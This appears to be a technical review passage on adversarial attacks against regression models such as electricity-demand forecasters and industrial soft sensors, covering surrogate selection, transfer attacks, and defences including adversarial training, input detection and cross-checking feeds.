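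A tester also has to decide which surrogates to try, since nobody knows which one a real attacker would build. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, suggest choosing them by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. The tester feeds a set of inputs to both networks and records the activations, which are the numbers that a layer produces for each input. For each network, the tester then makes a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. After adjusting each table so that its rows and columns average zero, the tester compares them:

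```
CKA = Σ K_ij · L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij² )
```

K_ij is the adjusted similarity of inputs i and j in the first network, and L_ij is their adjusted similarity in the second. The score is close to 1 if the same inputs are similar in both networks, and 0 if tables K and L are unrelated. The networks can have layers of different sizes because each table has one row and one column per input.

Cox and Bunzel recommend using more than two surrogates, with at least one similar to the target and one dissimilar. They suggest similarity thresholds of about 0.55 for the similar surrogate and 0.35 for the dissimilar one, because most convolutional image classifiers have similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.57 with each other. Their proposal includes no experiments, and there is no evidence that these thresholds suit regressors.

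CKA also has the same weakness as held-out error. On records where x₁ = x₂, the models x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ have identical outputs and therefore a CKA of 1, but an attack computed on the second can leave the first's output unchanged. A tester with access to the target can compare the models' slopes directly, which is a better guide for small perturbations. For a forecasting model, it may be more useful to vary the surrogates according to what an outsider would lack, for example by training one on data from a different period and another without one of the inputs.

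### Attacks outside the laboratory

A search of the research literature found no case in which someone used a surrogate to attack a regressor in operation. The search did not cover incident databases, so a case may be recorded there. Alecci and colleagues list several attacks on deployed systems, but they all involve classifiers or services that process text and images. The methods were often simple. Misspellings got past detectors of abusive language, image filters hid pornography, and invisible characters disrupted commercial text services.

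The lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a small attack would look like an ordinary forecast error. Suppose a forecaster's daily errors have a standard deviation of 20 MW, and an attacker raises the forecast by 8 MW on ten days. The average error over ten days varies by about 6 MW by chance, so even an operator who knew which days to examine couldn't be sure there had been an attack. Over fifty attacked days, the chance variation falls to just under 3 MW and the shift would be noticeable, but only if the operator had a reason to separate those days from the rest.

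An operator would notice a large error but might blame the weather service or a faulty sensor. To identify an attack, the operator would need to compare the inputs the model received with a trusted copy of the originals, and might still prefer not to publish the result. False inputs also don't show how someone chose them. A seller who exaggerates a house's floor area to raise an automated valuation may have used a surrogate model, or may have assumed that bigger houses are worth more.

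The lack of reports could equally mean that attackers have easier options. Someone who can alter a weather feed could raise every temperature by the same amount without training any model, and someone with access to the forecaster's output could change the forecast itself.

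## Experiments on defences

An operator can train the model to react less to false inputs, screen the inputs before the model uses them, or withhold something the attacker needs. Most tests on regressors cover the first two defences and use white-box attacks. These tests show whether a defence limits the damage in the worst case, but not whether it makes surrogate models less useful to an attacker.

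### Adversarial training and the linear case

Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed inputs paired with the true outcomes. For a regressor f with parameters θ, the operator solves

```
choose θ to minimise  (1/N) · Σ  max ( f(x_n + δ_n; θ) − y_n )²

where the maximum is over all δ_n with ‖δ_n‖ ≤ ε
```

Taking the maximum means attacking each of the N training records to make the model's error as large as possible, and taking the minimum means training the model as usual on the attacked records. Operators usually approximate the maximum with a few steps of PGD and repeat the attack as the parameters change.

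For a linear model with absolute error, the maximum has an exact formula. Let w be the weights, b the constant and r = w·x + b − y the residual. A perturbation δ changes the residual to r + w·δ. Under an L-infinity budget, w·δ can take any value between −ε‖w‖₁ and +ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker does the most damage by picking the end of this range that has the same sign as r, so

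```
max |r + w·δ|  =  |r| + ε · ‖w‖₁
```

The attack adds the same amount to the error on every record. With weights w = (3, 1, −2) and a budget ε = 0.1, it adds 0.6, so an error of 2 becomes 2.6. The training objective is therefore the ordinary MAE plus ε‖w‖₁.

The extra term is the same penalty as in lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) reports that adversarial training with an L-infinity budget also sets many weights to zero. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) shows that, for squared error, adversarial training gives the same weights as robust regression, which minimises the error under the worst change to the whole table of training inputs at once.

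The penalty rules out some of the slopes that fit the historical data equally well. Suppose again that x₁ equals x₂ in every record, and that the outcome is always 2x₁. The weights (3, −1) and (1, 1) both fit perfectly, but an attack adds 4ε to the first model's error and only 2ε to the second's. Adversarial training therefore rules out (3, −1) but allows any two non-negative weights that add up to 2.

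In this example, the protection does not reduce clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unperturbed inputs, as long as ε is smaller than the average size of x₁. With a larger ε, the penalty outweighs the fit and both weights become zero, so the model's output no longer depends on its inputs. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* proves a general version of the first case: below a certain budget, adversarial training returns the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. Real records contain noise, so even a small budget usually reduces clean accuracy somewhat.

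### Tests on demand forecasters

In *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020) proposed adversarial training for demand forecasters as an alternative to detecting outliers. They chose the training attacks so that the model would resist a range of attackers and still forecast reasonably well when not attacked.

*Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* tests a defence against an attacker who blocks weather inputs instead of changing them. The operator fills each gap with a zero or an average value. The training loss combines the error on clean inputs, the error when the attacker blocks inputs to raise the forecast, and the error when the attacker does so to lower it. Training with this loss cut the forecast shifts caused by the attack by more than half, while the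 MAPE on clean inputs rose by about 1%.

Because this white-box attack is exact, the model trains against the true worst case instead of a PGD approximation. But one pass through the 32,000 records took half an hour before the researchers ran the calculations in parallel. At that rate, the 150 training passes would take about three days.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) reports a more modest result for Spacetime, a newer type of forecaster that carries a summary of the series forward from one step to the next. Spacetime forecasts one customer's electricity consumption 12 hours ahead from the past 84 hours, with a MAPE of 6.53%. Anand and Pappas let the attacker make any change that doesn't raise a detector's alarm rate above its normal level, instead of limiting the change by a norm.

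The forecaster was first trained on clean data, then trained further on inputs perturbed by a PGD attack against it. This reduced the MAE under attack by up to 10%. The attacker knew both the forecaster and the detector, so the figure doesn't directly measure how well the defence works against transferred perturbations.

Anand and Pappas also designed attacks for someone without access to the forecaster. These attacks exploit its almost linear response to small input changes, and they caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size. The comparison probably overstates their advantage, because the paper's version of PGD stops at the first alarm or after a fixed number of steps. With small steps, it may finish well short of the largest change that the detector would miss. Even so, the result shows that hiding the gradients doesn't stop an attacker who can approximate the forecaster's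 response.

### A defence tested on transferred perturbations

*Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors* is unusual because it tests the defence with perturbations made on a surrogate. The target estimates a quality measure for silicon crystals from eight process readings. The surrogate is a smaller network with similar accuracy, and the researchers trained both on 10,000 records.

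The historical-gradient attack takes 20 steps of 0.0025 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1, so it can change each reading by at most 0.05. "Historical" refers to the attack's own earlier steps, not to historical data. The attack also pulls the output towards a physics-based model's estimate, so that an operator who compares the two won't become suspicious.

The researchers defended the target with domain-adaptive adversarial training. They split it into a part that extracts features from the readings and a part that turns those features into an estimate, then added a temporary classifier that predicts from the features whether an input is attacked or clean. They trained the first part to keep the estimates accurate while making the classifier fail, so that clean and attacked inputs lead to similar features.

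The table gives the MAE in thousandths. Both defended versions trained on perturbations from the historical-gradient attack.

| Test inputs | No defence | Ordinary adversarial training | Domain-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.2 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Historical-gradient attack | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| KGAA | 4.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| IDAO | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| RNAA | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Ordinary adversarial training nearly tripled the sensor's error on clean inputs. Even without an attack, the defended sensor was less accurate than the undefended sensor was under the historical-gradient attack. Domain-adaptive training slightly lowered the clean error and cut the errors from three attacks by more than 60%. However, it barely changed the error from RNAA, which the researchers consider one of the three most realistic attacks.

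These results probably overstate the protection against a determined attacker. The researchers made the training perturbations once, using a surrogate of the undefended sensor, and tested all versions of the sensor on the same perturbed inputs. An attacker might instead train a new surrogate on the defended sensor's outputs or apply adversarial training to the surrogate. The test set also had only 200 attacked records, and the table has no measure of spread.

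### A game between operator and adversary

Where people supply their own data, an operator can try to anticipate how they will lie. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* treats this as a game. The operator first chooses the weights of a linear model. The adversary then alters m training records so that the predictions come as close as possible to false targets, such as the true price of a house plus a fixed amount. This is a bilevel problem, because one optimisation contains another:

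```
choose w to minimise  max F(w, X)  over all X in S(w)

S(w) = all altered records X that bring the predictions as close
       as possible to the adversary's targets, within the limit
       on alterations
```

F is the mean squared error on the unaltered records plus the mean squared error on the altered ones, both measured against the true outcomes.

The method is "pessimistic" because it assumes that an adversary who is equally satisfied with several outcomes will choose the one that is worst for the operator. Suppose a seller wants a valuation of at least £520,000 for a house worth £500,000. One false description produces a valuation of £520,000 and another produces £560,000, and either satisfies the seller. An optimistic method assumes that the seller will pick the first and allows for an error of £20,000, while a pessimistic method allows for £60,000. The optimistic problem is easier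 to solve, but it assumes that the adversary will choose the outcome that is better for the operator despite having no reason to do so.

The benefit is less clear in the published linear model, because its adversary aims for one exact predicted value. For any given weights, all alterations that reach that value cause the operator the same error. Ties would matter more if the adversary accepted any value above a minimum, as in the example.

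The researchers limit each alteration by the cosine similarity between the altered and original records. They argue that without a limit the model would be trained against absurd lies, such as a house listed as next to the station when it is 4 km away. But cosine similarity compares only direction, so a record with every number doubled still counts as identical to the original.

The researchers tested the method on 4,898 wines with 11 features and 414 houses with six. In the test data, the adversary tried to raise the predictions by two standard deviations. Errors were lowest when the adversary could alter only one training record for the wines or two for the houses. With many more altered records, the error rose to about that of ordinary linear regression. They conclude that a model trained against too powerful an adversary performs worse.

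The test attacks were computed on one initial set of weights, not on each finished model. The defended models were therefore tested only against transferred perturbations, not against attacks designed for them. The graphs also show a single error for test sets that mix altered and unaltered records, so they don't show separately how much the defences reduce accuracy on unaltered records.

The method shows which features the adversary changed, and the researchers suggest that features needing only small changes are the most vulnerable. That inference is risky for a linear model, because an adversary may leave a feature almost unchanged when its weight is close to zero and falsifying it would barely affect the prediction.

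### Defended models as surrogates

An attacker can also use adversarial training on the surrogate. In the example with two equal inputs, an attack on an undefended surrogate with weights (3, −1) has no effect on a defended target with weights (1, 1). A defended surrogate might instead have weights (1.5, 0.5). An attack on it raises both inputs and moves the target's output by 2ε, as much as a white-box attack would. The defence has removed the slopes that vary between training runs, and another defended model can match the remaining slopes more easily.

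Two studies of image classifiers from late 2025 appear to conflict on whether attacks transfer better from robust surrogates. Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained models make better surrogates. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, find that a surrogate's robustness has no significant effect on transfer.

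Awad and colleagues compared surrogates with and without adversarial training. Fenaux and colleagues did too, but their finding about robustness comes from a separate test of surrogates that all had some defence. They took ten such models, from the least to the most robust, and correlated robustness with attack success. The correlations for nine attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With only ten models, correlations of that size can easily arise by chance, so the test doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

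The table shows the percentage of images from ImageNet, a large image collection, that the targets misclassified. The ranges for Fenaux and colleagues span three defended surrogates, with results averaged over nine attacks.

| Targets | Awad: ordinary surrogates | Awad: defended surrogates | Fenaux: no attack | Fenaux: undefended surrogates | Fenaux: defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
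| Undefended | 67.1% | 73.4% | 24.2% | 57.4% | 29.6–32.4% |
| Defended | 51.9% | 86.8% | 28.3% | 30.0% | 31.8–32.7% |

Both studies found that defended surrogates work better against defended targets. The effect is much larger in the first study, which used a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, while the second used 4. The 86.8% also includes mistakes the targets would have made anyway, since the adversarially trained models in that study misclassified 28% to 50% of unaltered images. This doesn't affect the comparison between surrogates, because they were tested against the same targets.

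The studies' real disagreement is about undefended targets, against which defended surrogates did slightly better in the first study and much worse in the second. The studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show the cause. Awad and colleagues used one attack, with a budget eight times as large as the one in their adversarial training. Fenaux and colleagues used nine other attacks and defended models from many different research groups.

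The choice of attack alone can change the result. One attack first retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate, which may undo some of its defence. On a collection of small colour images, using the most robust surrogate, this attack raised the error of undefended targets by 89.5 percentage points, while none of the other eight attacks raised it by more than 27.

Neither study tested regressors, but their shared result is a reason to include an adversarially trained surrogate when testing a defended regressor. Fenaux and colleagues found that testing with only undefended surrogates can underestimate the extra error on defended classifiers by a factor of up to 3.7.

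### Detecting false inputs

An operator can screen a model's inputs instead of changing the model. Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025), in *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, tested this on simulated data from a 5G network. Their target was a linear regression that predicts how much a radio signal weakens on its way to a user. White-box FGSM raised its mean squared error from 38.51 to 51.40. They trained a classifier made of decision trees to recognise attacked records. It had a precision and recall of about 98%, and removing the records it flagged lowered the error to 37.55.

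Detection was easy because the detector was trained on examples of the same attack it was tested on. The attack may also have been unusually easy to detect. The perturbation budget appears to be 10⁻¹⁰ for every input, in that input's own unit. A change of that size is negligible for a distance in metres but can be large for a received signal measured in watts. If the inputs were not rescaled, the attack probably worked almost entirely through inputs with tiny values and huge weights, where the detector could pick it up.

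Accuracy on balanced data is a poor guide to performance in everyday use. A precision and recall of 98% on equal numbers of clean and attacked records imply false alarms on about 1.7% of clean ones. If an attacker altered 100 of 100,000 records, the detector would catch 98 and wrongly flag about 1,700. Even if flagged records are removed, a forecaster still has to produce a number for those hours.

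Some methods try to repair an input instead of rejecting it. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe one that removes perturbations with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before a classifier identifies events in a power system. They note that making a model more robust often reduces its accuracy and increases computing time.

Another approach needs no examples of attacks. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, predict each important sensor's reading from other sensors and raise an alarm if the predicted and actual readings differ by more than a threshold. An attacker who changes one sensor's reading may also make another sensor's reading look wrong.

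Suppose three weather stations report the same temperature, and the detector predicts each from the average of the other two, with a threshold of 1°C. An attacker who controls one station can raise its reading by 1°C without triggering an alarm. An attacker who controls two can raise the first by 1.33°C if the second rises by 0.67°C. Raising the first any further would trigger an alarm there or at the third station. But an attacker who controls all three can raise them all by the same amount, however large. The check is therefore most effective against perturbations that move related inputs in opposite directions, which are also the ones that exploit slopes missing from the historical data.

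Ghafouri and colleagues tested their detectors on a simulated chemical plant against an attacker with complete knowledge of the system. Neural-network detectors predicted the sensors more accurately than linear ones but often allowed larger undetected attacks. The researchers then lowered the detection threshold for the sensor where an attack could do the most harm and raised it where an attack could do the least. For the linear detectors, this greatly reduced the effect of the worst attack without increasing the total number of false alarms. The experiments didn't include an attacker who doesn't know the detector and would therefore need a surrogate for it as well as for the target.

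### What secrecy protects

Keeping the parameters secret prevents a direct white-box attack, but an attacker can still train a surrogate on public records. The surrogate attacks by Chen and colleagues didn't need the targets' parameters. Other restrictions can help because each denies the attacker something different.

Restricting access to the records makes it harder to train a surrogate. This is possible for a factory's process data, but not for national electricity demand, which is already public. An operator could still withhold the model's past forecasts so that a surrogate can't copy the model's mistakes.

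Limiting queries makes it harder to measure the target's slopes or correct a surrogate. A limit of 100 queries a day would prevent the earlier 960-query attack from finishing in a day, but the attacker could still measure the slopes for all 24 temperatures twice. The limit would have no effect on an attacker who never queries the target.

Fenaux and colleagues examined whether an operator should hide that a model is defended. They treated this as a game in which the operator chooses a defended or undefended image classifier and the attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate. Announcing the operator's choice helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and data set, but by only 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, the gain was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on the other data set.

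Checking inputs against an independent source works even against an attacker with a perfect surrogate, because it limits what the attacker can change. The source has to be fully separate, since two weather feeds that rely on the same station would pass on the same false reading.

If two weather services often differ by 1.5°C, the operator running the check can't treat a difference of that size as an attack. On the hot day in the first toy example, raising both temperatures by 1.5°C would still add 24 MW to the forecast. The operator's choice of tolerance in effect sets the attacker's perturbation budget, and the operator can decide whether a 24 MW error is acceptable.
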